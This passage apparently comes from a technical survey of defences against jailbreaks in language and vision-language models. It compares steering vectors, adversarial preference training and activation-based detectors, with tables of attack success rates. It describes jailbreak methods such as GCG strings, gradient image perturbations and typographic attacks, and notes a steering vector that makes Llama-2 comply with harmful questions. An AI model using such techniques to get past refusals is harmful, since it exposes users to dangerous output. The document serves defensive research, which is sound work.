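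One of these questions is whether to keep some buried gold or report it to the authorities. Cao and colleagues appended "(A)", the option to keep it, added CAA's wealth-seeking vector and let Llama-2-7B continue. The model wrote that it could not recommend claiming the gold, even though CAA had counted the activation at "(A)" as an example of wealth-seeking.

BiPO instead uses complete answers and measures how the vector changes their probabilities. Let $a$ be the question's activations at one layer, $r_T$ an answer that shows the target behaviour, and $r_O$ an answer that shows its opposite. The relative effect of a vector $u$ is

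$$f(u) = \log\frac{\pi(r_T \mid a+u)}{\pi(r_T \mid a)} - \log\frac{\pi(r_O \mid a+u)}{\pi(r_O \mid a)}$$

BiPO trains $v$ to minimise $-\log\sigma\bigl(d\,\beta f(dv)\bigr)$, choosing $d$ at random as 1 or −1 for each batch. Adding the vector ($d = 1$) should make the model favour $r_T$, and subtracting it ($d = -1$) should make the model favour $r_O$. The unsteered model replaces DPO's reference model, and training updates only $v$.

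The gradient shows how this addresses the gap between detection and control:

$$\nabla_v L = -\beta\,\bigl[1-\sigma(d\,\beta f(dv))\bigr]\,\nabla f(dv)$$

BiPO starts from $v = 0$, so its first gradient step points along $\nabla f(0)$, the direction that most increases the probability of $r_T$ relative to $r_O$. If a model's tendency to refuse were $w \cdot h$, this direction would be $w$. The sign $d$ doesn't affect the first step, because both signs give the same gradient at $v = 0$. It matters later, when $v$ is long enough that adding and subtracting it no longer have equal and opposite effects.

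Cao and colleagues tested vectors on Llama-2-7B-chat with questions from AdvBench. "Freeform", another averaging method, uses written answers instead of letters. The GCG attack appends an optimised string of characters to the prompt. The cells give the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Test | No steering | CAA | Freeform | BiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, steered towards compliance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 73 |
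| Harmful questions with GCG strings, steered towards refusal | 16 | 16 | 3 | 0 |

The first row is the better evidence that BiPO finds a direction that controls refusal, since neither averaging method had any effect there. Defending against the attacks in the second row was easier, because only 16% succeeded without the defence and Cao and colleagues had optimised the strings against the unsteered model. Accuracy on MMLU stayed between 45.4% and 46.0% with steering, compared with 45.9% without. But they measured this using vectors for four persona traits, such as power-seeking, so it provides little evidence about whether the jailbreak vector causes over-refusal.

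A vector trained on Llama-2-7B-chat also steered persona traits in Vicuna-7B and in a Chinese model, both derived from Llama 2. A defender may therefore not need a new vector for every model in a family. LLaVA-1.5-7B contains a Vicuna model, so a vector trained on text alone might also work in a VLM, although Cao and colleagues didn't test this.

### SPO-VLM's starting vector

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization*, extended this approach to VLMs. Their method, SPO-VLM, builds a steering vector by averaging and then refines it with a form of PPO. (SRT, a method for transferring safety between text and images, also optimises a direction.)

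Stage I computes a difference in means, $v_j$, from each of three datasets and adds the results with fixed weights:

$$v_0 = 0.5\,v_1 + 0.4\,v_2 + 0.4\,v_3$$

The datasets are RealToxicityPrompts, AdvBench and Anthropic_Harmful, a collection of prompts that people wrote to draw harmful answers out of language models.

There is some evidence that adding vectors together preserves their separate effects. When Cao and colleagues added their wealth-seeking vector to their power-seeking one, the power-seeking score rose slightly, from 2.38 to 2.67 on a scale of 1 to 4. Safety vectors for similar kinds of harm might combine at least as well.

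However, the length of the sum depends on how closely the vectors' directions align. If all three had length 1, $v_0$ would have length 1.3 if they pointed the same way and $\sqrt{0.25+0.16+0.16} \approx 0.75$ if they were perpendicular to each other. The formula also doesn't scale the vectors to equal length, so a dataset whose two groups lie far apart can dominate the sum despite a smaller weight.

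The weights in this construction are the same for every input, although Wu and colleagues call it "adaptive". In ASTRA's adaptive steering, the push depends on the current activation. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes CAST as adding its vector only when a classifier or other trigger detects harmful intent. SPO-VLM's push might still vary with the input at inference if it applies its steering strengths (10 for LLaVA and 7 for the other two models) through ASTRA's formula, but its training formulas simply add $v$ to the activations.

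The term "layer-specific" also overstates what the experiments show. Any steering vector is specific to the layer it came from, and SPO-VLM steers only one layer per model, the same one as ASTRA. The term would better suit a method that learned a separate vector or weight for each of several layers.

### Refining the vector with rewards

Stage II trains on examples with four parts: a text prompt, an image, a response $r_T$ that shows the desired behaviour and a response $r_O$ that shows the undesired one. Each round of training has five steps:

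1. The steered VLM answers the prompt and image.
2. A reward function scores the answer for toxicity and adds a score for how well the image matches a caption.
3. The critic predicts the reward, and the method computes the advantage.
4. The method compares how likely $r_T$ and $r_O$ are with steering and without it.
5. A PPO-style update changes the steering vector, and a separate update improves the critic.

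The objective is sequence-level, meaning that it uses the probability of a whole response, whereas RLHF usually works token by token. The critic is a small two-layer network that takes the VLM's final-layer activations as input. The VLM stays frozen, so Stage II trains only the critic and a single vector, which has 5,120 entries in a 13B LLaVA model. The unsteered VLM provides the baseline probabilities, so no separate reference model takes up memory.

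The toxicity reward depends on a classifier's score $t$, from 0 for harmless text to 1 for highly toxic text:

$$R_{\mathrm{tox}} = 2\,\bigl(e^{-\beta t} - 0.5\bigr)$$

Wu and colleagues do not specify the value of $\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, an answer with $t = 0.1$ receives a reward of $2(0.819 - 0.5) = 0.64$, and an answer with $t = 0.9$ receives $2(0.165 - 0.5) = -0.67$. The reward changes sign at $t = \ln 2/\beta$, or about 0.35 here. A larger $\beta$ lowers this threshold, so answers with milder toxicity receive a negative reward.

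This reward is poorly suited to dangerous instructions, which can score low on toxicity. A poison recipe with $t = 0.01$ would receive a reward of 0.96, the same as a polite refusal with that score. SPO-VLM can therefore learn to distinguish them only from its preference pairs.

A reward model trained on human comparisons can draw finer distinctions. Bachu and colleagues report two answers from LLaVA-1.5 to a request for a bomb recipe. Their reward model gave 0.167 to an answer that only claimed LLaVA could make a bomb, and −1.33 to one that began to list materials. Llama Guard marked both answers as unsafe, but the reward model still gave the first a positive score.

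### Two problems in the printed formulas

The preprint of SPO-VLM contains two formulas that would not work as intended if someone implemented them literally. The first replaces PPO's ratio $K$ with a difference between two ratios:

$$\delta = \frac{\pi(r_T \mid a+v)}{\pi(r_T \mid a)} - \frac{\pi(r_O \mid a+v)}{\pi(r_O \mid a)}$$

The objective then clips $\delta$ to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, as PPO does with $K$. But $K$ starts at 1, the middle of that range, whereas $\delta$ is zero when the vector has no effect. A Stage I vector will usually have some effect, but nothing ensures that $\delta$ is near 1.

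With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta$ near zero, a positive advantage pushes $\delta$ upwards until it reaches 1.2. With a negative advantage, the minimum in the objective selects the constant $0.8A$, so its gradient is zero. The most toxic answers would therefore have no effect on the vector at first. Once $\delta$ exceeded 0.8, they would push the vector towards the undesired response $r_O$, because the advantage is calculated for the answer the model has just generated, whereas $\delta$ compares two stored responses.

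The difference also treats the two stored responses unequally. Making $r_O$ impossible adds at most 1 to $\delta$, because a probability can't fall below zero. But making each token of a 100-token $r_T$ 1% more likely multiplies the probability of the whole response by $1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$, which adds 1.7. BiPO avoids this by taking logarithms before subtracting.

The second problem is the sign of the visual reward:

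$$R_{\mathrm{visual}} = -\cos(\bar{I}, \bar{C})$$

$\bar{I}$ and $\bar{C}$ are the average activations of the image tokens and the caption tokens. Wu and colleagues want to reward agreement between image and caption, but the printed formula gives a close match with a cosine of 0.8 a reward of −0.8, and gives a complete mismatch a higher reward. Removing the minus sign would fix this.

Even with its sign changed, the visual reward in the formula depends on the image and caption and has no term for the model's answer. If the caption is fixed, every answer about an image gets the same visual reward, and a good critic will learn to predict it and subtract it out. This reward can influence the steering vector only if steering changes the caption or the activations used in the comparison.

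These problems are in the printed formulas, and the experimental code may well differ. Stage II improved the safety scores, which would be surprising if the code had followed the paper exactly. Anyone reimplementing SPO-VLM would need to work out the correct form of both formulas before trying to reproduce its results.

### What SPO-VLM achieved

Wu and colleagues compared SPO-VLM with ASTRA and with no defence. They measured toxicity with Detoxify and used a classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, to determine whether attacks had succeeded. Each cell lists the results for no defence, ASTRA and SPO-VLM, in that order, and lower is better.

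| Model | RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity (%) | AdvBench, ASR (%) | Anthropic_Harmful, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 38.18 / 10.21 / 9.28 | 19.19 / 5.93 / 4.77 | 73.50 / 4.87 / 3.21 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.65 / 14.18 / 11.54 | 75.00 / 7.69 / 6.38 | 55.17 / 5.17 / 4.48 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 85.74 / 81.44 / 50.37 | 36.80 / 5.76 / 4.39 | 74.00 / 24.13 / 12.18 |

SPO-VLM has the lowest figure in every comparison, but most of its average advantage over ASTRA comes from LLaVA. Its average toxicity score is 11.55 points lower than ASTRA's, with gaps of 31.07 points on LLaVA, 2.64 on Qwen2-VL and 0.93 on MiniGPT-4. Without LLaVA, the average gap is only 1.79 points. On Anthropic_Harmful, excluding LLaVA reduces the average gap from 4.77 points to 1.18. On AdvBench, the gaps for all three models are between 1.1 and 1.4 points. Differences that small could be noise, and the table has no confidence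 intervals.

Even the large gain on LLaVA is partly due to ASTRA lowering that model's toxicity by only about four points. With SPO-VLM, LLaVA's toxicity score of 50.37% was still higher than the score of either other model without a defence.

The next table shows visual understanding tests in the same order, and higher scores are better. Wu and colleagues describe SQA as single-choice questions, which fits ScienceQA, but they cite a different dataset with the same initials. They use "CogVLM" to name a captioning score that averages three measures of overlap with reference text.

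| Model | MM-Vet | SQA | CogVLM | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 32.58 / 17.70 / 31.11 | 68.10 / 65.35 / 66.20 | 74 / 69 / 70 | 1742 / 1086 / 1370 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.13 / 48.66 / 49.80 | 79.13 / 80.99 / 81.82 | 41 / 45 / 51 | 1630 / 685 / 1753 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 28.60 / 14.90 / 20.19 | 74.38 / 56.03 / 60.37 | 59 / 56 / 55 | 1560 / 1320 / 1489 |

Wu and colleagues are too generous when they describe strong performance "without compromising visual understanding capabilities" in the conference proceedings abstract. LLaVA's MM-Vet score falls from 28.60 to 20.19, a loss of 29%, and its SQA score falls by 14 points. MiniGPT-4 loses about a fifth of its MME score. SPO-VLM's safety gain over ASTRA is largest on LLaVA, which also loses the most visual ability.

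Qwen2-VL, however, scores higher with SPO-VLM than without it on all four tests. It is hard to see why steering away from harm should raise a captioning score from 41 to 51. Steering may change the length or style of the captions, which would affect any measure of overlap with a reference text.

Neither table measures over-refusal, which utility scores like these can miss.

### How much the second stage adds

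Wu and colleagues tested the two stages separately on Qwen2-VL:

| Configuration | RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity (%) | AdvBench, ASR (%) | Anthropic_Harmful, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.65 | 75.00 | 55.17 |
| Stage I | 20.97 | 10.96 | 5.09 |
| Stages I and II | 11.54 | 6.38 | 4.48 |

The averaged vector accounts for 93% of the total reduction on AdvBench and 99% on Anthropic_Harmful. Preference optimisation contributes much more on toxicity, about half of the reduction.

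The choice of reward can explain that difference. Stage II rewards low scores from a toxicity classifier, for which Wu and colleagues cite Detoxify, and the evaluation also uses Detoxify. Training with the classifier used for evaluation can lower the score without making answers safer in other respects. The HarmBench classifier gives more independent evidence. On that measure, Stage II lowered the ASR by 4.58 points on AdvBench and 0.61 points on Anthropic_Harmful.

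Stage II still seems worthwhile, since without it SPO-VLM would have been behind ASTRA on two of the three tests for Qwen2-VL, the only model in the experiment. LLaVA would have been more informative because it accounted for most of the average gain. The experiment also omits visual scores, so it can't show whether the visual reward preserved any ability, and it doesn't compare the PPO-style training with BiPO's simpler loss from the same starting vector.

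### Familiar data and a single rival

SPO-VLM's safety table reports results on the same three datasets that Stage I uses to build its vectors. The paper doesn't specify whether the individual prompts differ, but even if they do, they share sources and style. The three are also text datasets, and the paper doesn't identify the images that accompany them in the main tests, so the table is weak evidence of how well SPO-VLM resists perturbation attacks.

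The transfer test on MM-SafetyBench is more demanding because the vectors were built without that benchmark. SPO-VLM had a lower ASR than ASTRA and the undefended model on all three VLMs. For MiniGPT-4, Wu and colleagues report a reduction in ASR of over 30% relative to the original model. This suggests that vectors built from text datasets can help against some image-based attacks, although many of the requests concern similar kinds of harm.

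A safety prompt would have been an obvious baseline here, since AdaShield-A greatly reduced MiniGPT-4's ASR on this benchmark in the DefenSee experiments. Wu and colleagues cite AdaShield but don't compare SPO-VLM with it. SPO-VLM's lead over ASTRA is therefore little evidence of whether refining a vector is worth the effort when a developer could write a prompt instead.

ASTRA itself did far worse in this comparison than in its own paper. Each cell shows the MM-Vet score without ASTRA, then with it.

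| Model | ASTRA's paper | SPO-VLM's paper |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 19.40 / 20.62 | 32.58 / 17.70 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 32.62 / 30.55 | 28.60 / 14.90 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.13 / 48.66 | 49.13 / 48.66 |

For MiniGPT-4, even the undefended scores differ by 13 points. The Qwen2-VL figures are identical to two decimal places, which would be remarkable for two separate runs scored by a language model. Wu and colleagues probably took them from Wang, Wang and Zhang, who used a sample of 100 MM-Vet questions. If so, the two defences may have answered different questions in that row. (There is another odd match. The 30.65% toxicity score for undefended Qwen2-VL is what Wang, Wang and Zhang report for MiniGPT-4 with an ordinary image. It could be a coincidence or a misplaced number.)

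ASTRA's MME score of 685 on Qwen2-VL is also suspicious. Random guessing earns about 75 of the 200 points available on each of MME's 14 tasks, or about 1,050 in total (750 if only the ten perception tasks count), so ASTRA scored below chance either way. A model that understood images so badly should not have kept its MM-Vet score. More likely, the steered model stopped replying with a plain "yes" or "no", or there was an error in the set-up.

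Zeng and colleagues tested ASTRA on different model sizes and found that it lowered MM-Vet scores by 2.5 to 3.6 points. ASTRA therefore probably reduces utility more than its inventors reported, but much less than the comparison with SPO-VLM implies. SPO-VLM's apparent advantage in utility depends heavily on which figure is right.

### Training the model's weights

A steering vector has a few thousand adjustable numbers, whereas preference optimisation of a model's weights can adjust hundreds of millions. In *Adversary-Aware DPO*, Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025) used this extra freedom to train two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, against perturbation attacks. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weight matrices in place and trains smaller matrices that modify them.

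Their method, ADPO, adds adversarial training to DPO in two places:

1. For each harmful request, projected gradient descent finds a small image perturbation $\delta^{*}$ that makes the rejected, harmful answer more likely.
2. The developer trains a reference model to give the safe answer despite the perturbation, and to keep answering ordinary questions.
3. DPO then trains the final model on perturbed images, with this hardened model as its reference.

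The loss in the last step is

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x_I+\delta^{*},\,x_T)}{\pi_{\mathrm{AT}}(y_w \mid x_I,\,x_T)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x_I+\delta^{*},\,x_T)}{\pi_{\mathrm{AT}}(y_l \mid x_I,\,x_T)}\right)$$

where $x_I$ is the image, $x_T$ is the text and $\pi_{\mathrm{AT}}$ is the hardened reference model. The model in training sees the attacked image, while the reference sees the clean one. The training set was small, with 200 harmful pairs of image and text and 500 ordinary examples.

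The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. VisualAdv uses one perturbation for all requests, and MMPGDBlank computes a separate image for each. The text jailbreaks came with images related to the task. The first four numeric columns give the ASR in percent.

| Training | VisualAdv | MMPGDBlank | Typographic | Text jailbreaks | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 84.0 | 22.2 | 42.0 | 29.9 |
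| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.0 | 76.0 | 0.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| DPO | 12.0 | 33.0 | 0.7 | 9.6 | 28.9 |
| DPO with perturbed images | 7.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 9.1 | 28.9 |
| DPO with hardened reference | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
| ADPO (both changes) | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 24.2 |

Ordinary safety training nearly eliminated typographic attacks but left the model vulnerable to MMPGDBlank. ADPO stopped almost all of these attacks but lowered the MM-Vet score by 5.7 points. Most of that drop comes from the hardened reference model. Adding perturbed images to DPO without hardening the reference model reduced MMPGDBlank's success rate from 33.0% to 8.5% and left the MM-Vet score at 28.9, though the score on LLaVABench, a set of open questions about images, fell from 54.4 to 51.6. A developer who cares about the quality of ordinary answers might reasonably prefer that version.

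Results on LLaVA-1.6 were similar. MMPGDBlank's success rate fell from 48.5% to 7.0% with DPO and to zero with ADPO, while the MM-Vet score fell from 43.1 to 38.3 with DPO and 37.6 with ADPO. Text jailbreaks succeeded 27.1% of the time with DPO and 8.4% with ADPO. The score on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, fell from 500 to 433, which would matter to someone using the model on scanned documents.

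ADPO performs best against the kind of optimisation it trains on, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge that they generated perturbations only with projected gradient descent. They also chose the balance between safety and utility partly based on false alarms on MM-Vet, so the MM-Vet scores in the table are not fully independent of the tuning.

ADPO changes the model's activations as well as its weights. In the original LLaVA-1.5, perturbation attacks moved the final activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. After ADPO, the attacked requests stayed closer to the harmful group. Weng and colleagues also tried perturbing activations instead of pixels during training. With both parts of ADPO, the results were similar, with a 2.0% attack success rate for MMPGDBlank and an MM-Vet score of 25.1. Without the hardened reference model, the attack success rate was 31.5%, almost as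 high as with plain DPO. Weng and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to particular activation patterns.

Freezing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a smaller loss of ability than training them. SPO-VLM lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's MM-Vet score by 8.4 points, a larger drop than ADPO caused in the 7B version, although the comparison is rough because the model sizes and test conditions differ. A practical advantage of steering vectors is that a developer can change their strength or turn them off for a given request without retraining, though LoRA's added matrices can also be removed.

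Bachu and colleagues used PPO to address a different weakness. LLaVA-1.5 normally takes image features from the second-last layer of its vision encoder. Taking them from an earlier layer saves computation, but it gives the language model inputs unlike those it was trained on. The model refused openly harmful questions paired with ordinary photographs when it used the normal features, but often complied when it used features from an earlier layer.

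Their remedy, layer-wise PPO, feeds features from a chosen encoder layer to the language model and trains that model to answer safely. The encoder and projector stay frozen, and a penalty keeps the language model close to its original version. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after training, averaged over groups of encoder layers.

| Test set | Layers 1–8 (%) | Layers 17–24 (%) | All layers (%) |
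|---|---|---|---|
| 100 custom prompts | 75.38 / 45.15 | 48.50 / 21.25 | 64.62 / 37.96 |
| Requests from MiniJailbreak-V28K | 53.79 / 18.40 | 48.62 / 3.53 | 50.58 / 10.50 |
| AdvBench requests with ordinary photographs | 83.33 / 67.89 | 51.20 / 21.60 | 62.68 / 42.42 |

Average accuracy on VQA-v2, a large set of questions about images, fell only slightly, from 48.73% to 48.23%. The training worked best for the later encoder layers, which are also the ones a developer might plausibly use. With features from the first eight layers, the model answered only about a quarter of the VQA-v2 questions correctly even before the safety training.

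After layer-wise PPO, the custom prompts and the AdvBench requests still succeeded about 40% of the time on average. The method also targets one encoder layer at a time, and Bachu and colleagues call for methods that cover the layers together. The threat is narrower than the others because a user who can only submit images and text can't choose which encoder layer the model reads. It mainly concerns developers who shorten the encoder to save computation and assume that the model will still refuse harmful requests.

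## Tests against unfamiliar and adaptive attacks

If successful jailbreaks share an internal state, a representation-level defence should work better than a prompt-level one against attacks that are new to both. Comparing attack success rates across papers can't show whether this is true, because the same defence can score very differently in different papers, as AdaShield's static prompt and ASTRA both do.

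### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of the two defences requires testing both on the same model, with the same requests and images, and using the same judge to score the answers. In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful only if the answer is harmful, fulfils the request and is reasonably detailed. A judge that checks only for harmful content would give a higher success rate for the same answers.

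The defences also need equal tuning. If researchers choose a steering strength using examples of the test attack but take a safety prompt unchanged from an older paper, steering has an advantage that doesn't come from acting on representations rather than the prompt. In a test of unfamiliar attacks, developers should not have used those attacks to build or tune either defence.

The hardest condition to meet is matched over-refusal. Any defence can lower its attack success rate (ASR) by refusing more, so researchers should compare defences at settings where they refuse the same share of harmless requests. Steering has a strength that they can adjust for this purpose, but a safety prompt usually doesn't. One way round the problem is to calculate what would happen if the prompt applied to a random fraction $q$ of requests:

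$$\mathrm{ASR}(q) = q\,\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{prompt}} + (1-q)\,\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{none}}$$

The same formula works for over-refusal. In an invented example, an undefended model has an ASR of 60% and refuses 2% of harmless requests. A safety prompt lowers ASR to 10% but raises over-refusal to 12%, while steering gives 20% and 7%. The prompt has the lower ASR, but applying it to only half of the requests, which would match steering's 7% over-refusal, would give an ASR of 35%. Steering is therefore clearly better at that level of over-refusal.

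An adaptive test needs a separate attack for each defence, because an image optimised against a steered model is not adapted to a safety prompt. The attacks also need the same computing budget.

### ASTRA against prompt-level defences

Wang, Wang and Zhang met some of these conditions when they compared ASTRA with three prompt-level defences. They turned 55 photographs into perturbation attacks, using 25 for validation and 30 for testing. They tested with 110 harmful requests from AdvBench and a collection of adversarial prompts published by Anthropic, pairing each request with a random attack image. They scored the answers with the HarmBench classifier.

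The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent when the perturbation had no size limit. The two text-based steering methods build their vectors from text alone, one from refusals and the other from jailbreak templates. The last row comes from Zhu and colleagues, who used the same set-up.

| Defence | MiniGPT-4-13B | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.64 | 76.36 | 53.64 |
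| Self-reminder | 43.64 | 58.18 | 22.73 |
| ECSO | 37.27 | 32.73 | 20.00 |
| JailGuard | 28.18 | 15.45 | 17.27 |
| Text-based steering, refusals | 16.36 | 52.73 | 19.09 |
| Text-based steering, jailbreak templates | 42.73 | 74.55 | 29.09 |
| ASTRA | 9.09 | 15.45 | 12.43 |
| NullSteer | 7.32 | 13.25 | 10.25 |

On MiniGPT-4, ASTRA let through the equivalent of 10 requests out of 110, and JailGuard let through 31. Treating the requests as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about 9 to 29 percentage points, but the true interval is probably somewhat wider because the requests share 30 images. The two defences tied on Qwen2-VL, and the gap of about five points on LLaVA is well within the margin of error.

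ASTRA's advantage is more consistent across the four perturbation limits. Its average ASR was lower than JailGuard's by 17.8 points on MiniGPT-4 and 7.9 points on Qwen2-VL. On LLaVA, where ECSO was the best prompt-level defence, ASTRA's average was 9.8 points lower than ECSO's.

On Qwen2-VL, both text-based steering methods did worse than ECSO and JailGuard, which work on the input, and the steering method built from jailbreak templates barely helped. The choice of steering direction therefore mattered at least as much as the decision to act on activations.

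Wang, Wang and Zhang also measured how often the undefended models complied when the requests came with an ordinary photograph. The rates were 24.55% for MiniGPT-4, zero for Qwen2-VL and 13.64% for LLaVA. On MiniGPT-4, ASTRA brought the ASR well below this rate, so it did more than cancel the effect of the attack image. On Qwen2-VL, 15.45% of attacks still succeeded with ASTRA, although the undefended model complied with none of the requests when they came with an ordinary photograph.

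The comparison favours ASTRA in several ways. For each perturbation limit, Wang, Wang and Zhang built the steering vector from attack images with the same limit. They also chose its strength using validation images from the same kind of attack, and describe no similar tuning for the other defences. A real defender wouldn't know the attacker's limit, and a mismatch can matter even within one family of attacks. Vectors built from unlimited perturbations worked less well against smaller perturbations.

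The self-reminder is the only safety prompt in the comparison, although AdaShield would probably have been a stronger baseline. Wang, Wang and Zhang ran XSTest, which measures over-refusal, on ASTRA and the undefended models, but not on the self-reminder, ECSO or JailGuard. ASTRA's lower ASR may well reflect a better trade-off between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests, but the experiment can't show this without over-refusal results for the other defences.

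NullSteer's results don't provide independent confirmation. Every figure that Zhu and colleagues give for the other defences matches ASTRA's paper to the last digit, so they evidently reused those results. (Their description of them is also too harsh. They describe the self-reminder, JailGuard and ECSO as typically having an ASR above 50%, but only one of the 36 figures in their own table is that high.)

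### Images unlike those used to build the vector

Wang, Wang and Zhang then tested ASTRA on attacks they had not used to build it. They took the vector from perturbation attacks limited to 16/255 and kept the strength they had already chosen.

Some of the new attacks were still perturbations. These used 12 images, including sketches, paintings and stripes, with 55 requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. They were made with PGD and two related optimisation methods, Auto-PGD and MI-FGSM. The other attacks came from MM-SafetyBench and hid the harmful part of the request in a generated picture, in writing, or in both. Each of these three types had 80 items, ten from each of eight scenarios.

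Each cell in the table gives the ASR in percent with no defence, with ASTRA and with NullSteer, which Zhu and colleagues tested in the same way. The perturbations were limited to 32/255.

| Attack | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.18 / 12.73 / 9.43 | 80.00 / 14.55 / 13.86 | 74.55 / 1.82 / 1.70 |
| Auto-PGD | 76.36 / 10.91 / 9.42 | 77.57 / 15.76 / 14.35 | 90.30 / 0.61 / 0.61 |
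| MI-FGSM | 79.09 / 13.64 / 12.71 | 78.18 / 18.18 / 17.28 | 89.09 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Picture | 13.75 / 3.75 / 2.35 | 20.00 / 11.25 / 9.86 | 18.75 / 8.75 / 7.65 |
| Picture and writing | 43.25 / 8.75 / 6.28 | 61.25 / 40.00 / 38.50 | 55.00 / 25.00 / 24.00 |
| Writing | 43.75 / 11.25 / 11.57 | 38.75 / 33.75 / 32.53 | 22.50 / 6.25 / 5.80 |

ASTRA transferred very well to the new perturbations. This is useful because a defender can't predict which photograph or optimiser an attacker will choose. But all three optimisers use gradients to shift pixels towards a harmful answer, so this tests transfer to new examples more than to a new kind of attack.

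The bottom three rows are the harder test, and the results there depend on the model. On MiniGPT-4, the vector stopped about three quarters or more of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. On Qwen2-VL, 40% of attacks that combined a picture with writing still worked. When the attacks used writing alone, ASTRA stopped only the equivalent of four in 80, and NullSteer did almost no better.

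Wang, Wang and Zhang suggest that ASTRA transfers because its vector captures a harmful direction common to all these attacks. The Qwen2-VL results fit this explanation poorly. Text in an image may jailbreak Qwen2-VL through a different internal state from the one that perturbations produce, or the state may be the same but the steering too weak for these inputs. Building a second vector from Qwen2-VL's own typographic jailbreaks would help to distinguish these possibilities.

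As with the lizard photographs, ASTRA sometimes made the model give an unrelated answer instead of refusing. In one example, a street scene has a phrase about evading taxes written underneath, and the user asks for the steps of that activity. The undefended LLaVA suggests hiding the taxes in a double-decker bus, which is not a workable method. With ASTRA, it gives advice on walking safely through traffic.

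The table includes no prompt-level defence, so it doesn't show whether steering works better against unfamiliar attacks than a safety prompt does. A prompt might have done better in the rows where ASTRA was weakest, since AdaShield stopped most MM-SafetyBench attacks in *MMJ-Bench*, although on other models and with a different set-up. SPO-VLM's transfer test doesn't include a prompt-level defence either.

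### Studies that come closer

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran both kinds of defence on the same unfamiliar attacks, though only for detection. Their own detector, LoD, learns from ordinary safe and unsafe requests and sees no jailbreaks during training. It works as follows:

1. At each layer $\ell$, a linear classifier estimates the probability that the request is unsafe, $C_\ell = \sigma(w_\ell \cdot h^\ell + b_\ell)$.
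2. LoD collects the probabilities from the layers with accurate classifiers into a vector $S$.
3. An autoencoder, trained only on safe requests, compresses $S$ and reconstructs it as $\hat{S}$.
4. If the error $\lVert \hat{S} - S \rVert^2$ exceeds a threshold, LoD flags the request.

The autoencoder should reconstruct the pattern of a safe request well and an unfamiliar pattern badly. Poor reconstruction in the middle layers can therefore indicate a jailbreak even if the final layers no longer favour a refusal.

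The table gives each detector's average and lowest AUROC across five attacks. MirrorCheck, CIDER and JailGuard use only the model's inputs and outputs. GradSafe uses gradients, while HiddenDetect and LoD use activations.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | 0.55 / 0.37 | 0.49 / 0.27 | 0.58 / 0.42 |
| CIDER | 0.45 / 0.24 | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.42 / 0.13 |
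| JailGuard | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.27 | 0.74 / 0.53 |
| GradSafe | 0.73 / 0.06 | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.75 / 0.45 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.68 / 0.34 | 0.94 / 0.89 |
| LoD | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

On average, the internal detectors did better on every model, but their worst results were not always better. On LLaVA, GradSafe scored 0.06 against the UMK attack, so it ranked almost every attack as safer than the harmless questions. JailGuard's lowest score on that model was 0.62, higher than the lowest score of either older internal method.

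LoD's advantage comes from what it extracts from the activations, not just from having access to them. When Liang and colleagues gave its autoencoder raw activations instead of the layer-by-layer probabilities, the average AUROC was between 0.15 and 0.48, worse than chance.

LoD's near-perfect scores are also partly due to an easy test. The harmless inputs were ordinary questions about images and the attacks came mostly from MM-SafetyBench, so the two groups differed in subject as well as intent. When Liang and colleagues replaced the harmless questions with ones from a newer version of MM-Vet, LoD's average fell to between 0.97 and 0.98. JailGuard's fell much further on LLaVA, from 0.73 to 0.48, perhaps because answers to open-ended questions vary between altered copies of an input even when the input is harmless. Neither set of harmless questions was designed to include requests that sound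 alarming.

Liang and colleagues also compared the detectors at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is one way to match them on over-refusal. At that rate, most of the older methods caught few attacks, and often almost none. The results are good evidence that internal signals can help detect unfamiliar attacks, but weaker evidence for steering, because a developer who uses LoD can block a flagged request without changing any activations.

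Jia and colleagues built a common benchmark with 13 attacks and 15 defences. They tested the prompt-level defences on GPT-4o, a commercial model. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, for some of these defences. Among the attacks, CS-DJ surrounds the request with distracting images, MML disguises it in a form that the model has to decode, and HIMRD splits it between image and text. QGuard is a defence that filters inputs.

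| Defence | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.00 | 9.67 | 56.60 | 12.87 |
| AdaShield-S | 9.07 | 1.27 | 37.93 | 1.40 |
| JailGuard | 3.13 | 9.13 | 56.13 | 10.07 |
| ECSO | 13.20 | 8.27 | 27.47 | 5.67 |
| QGuard | 18.67 | 2.60 | 0.13 | 1.13 |

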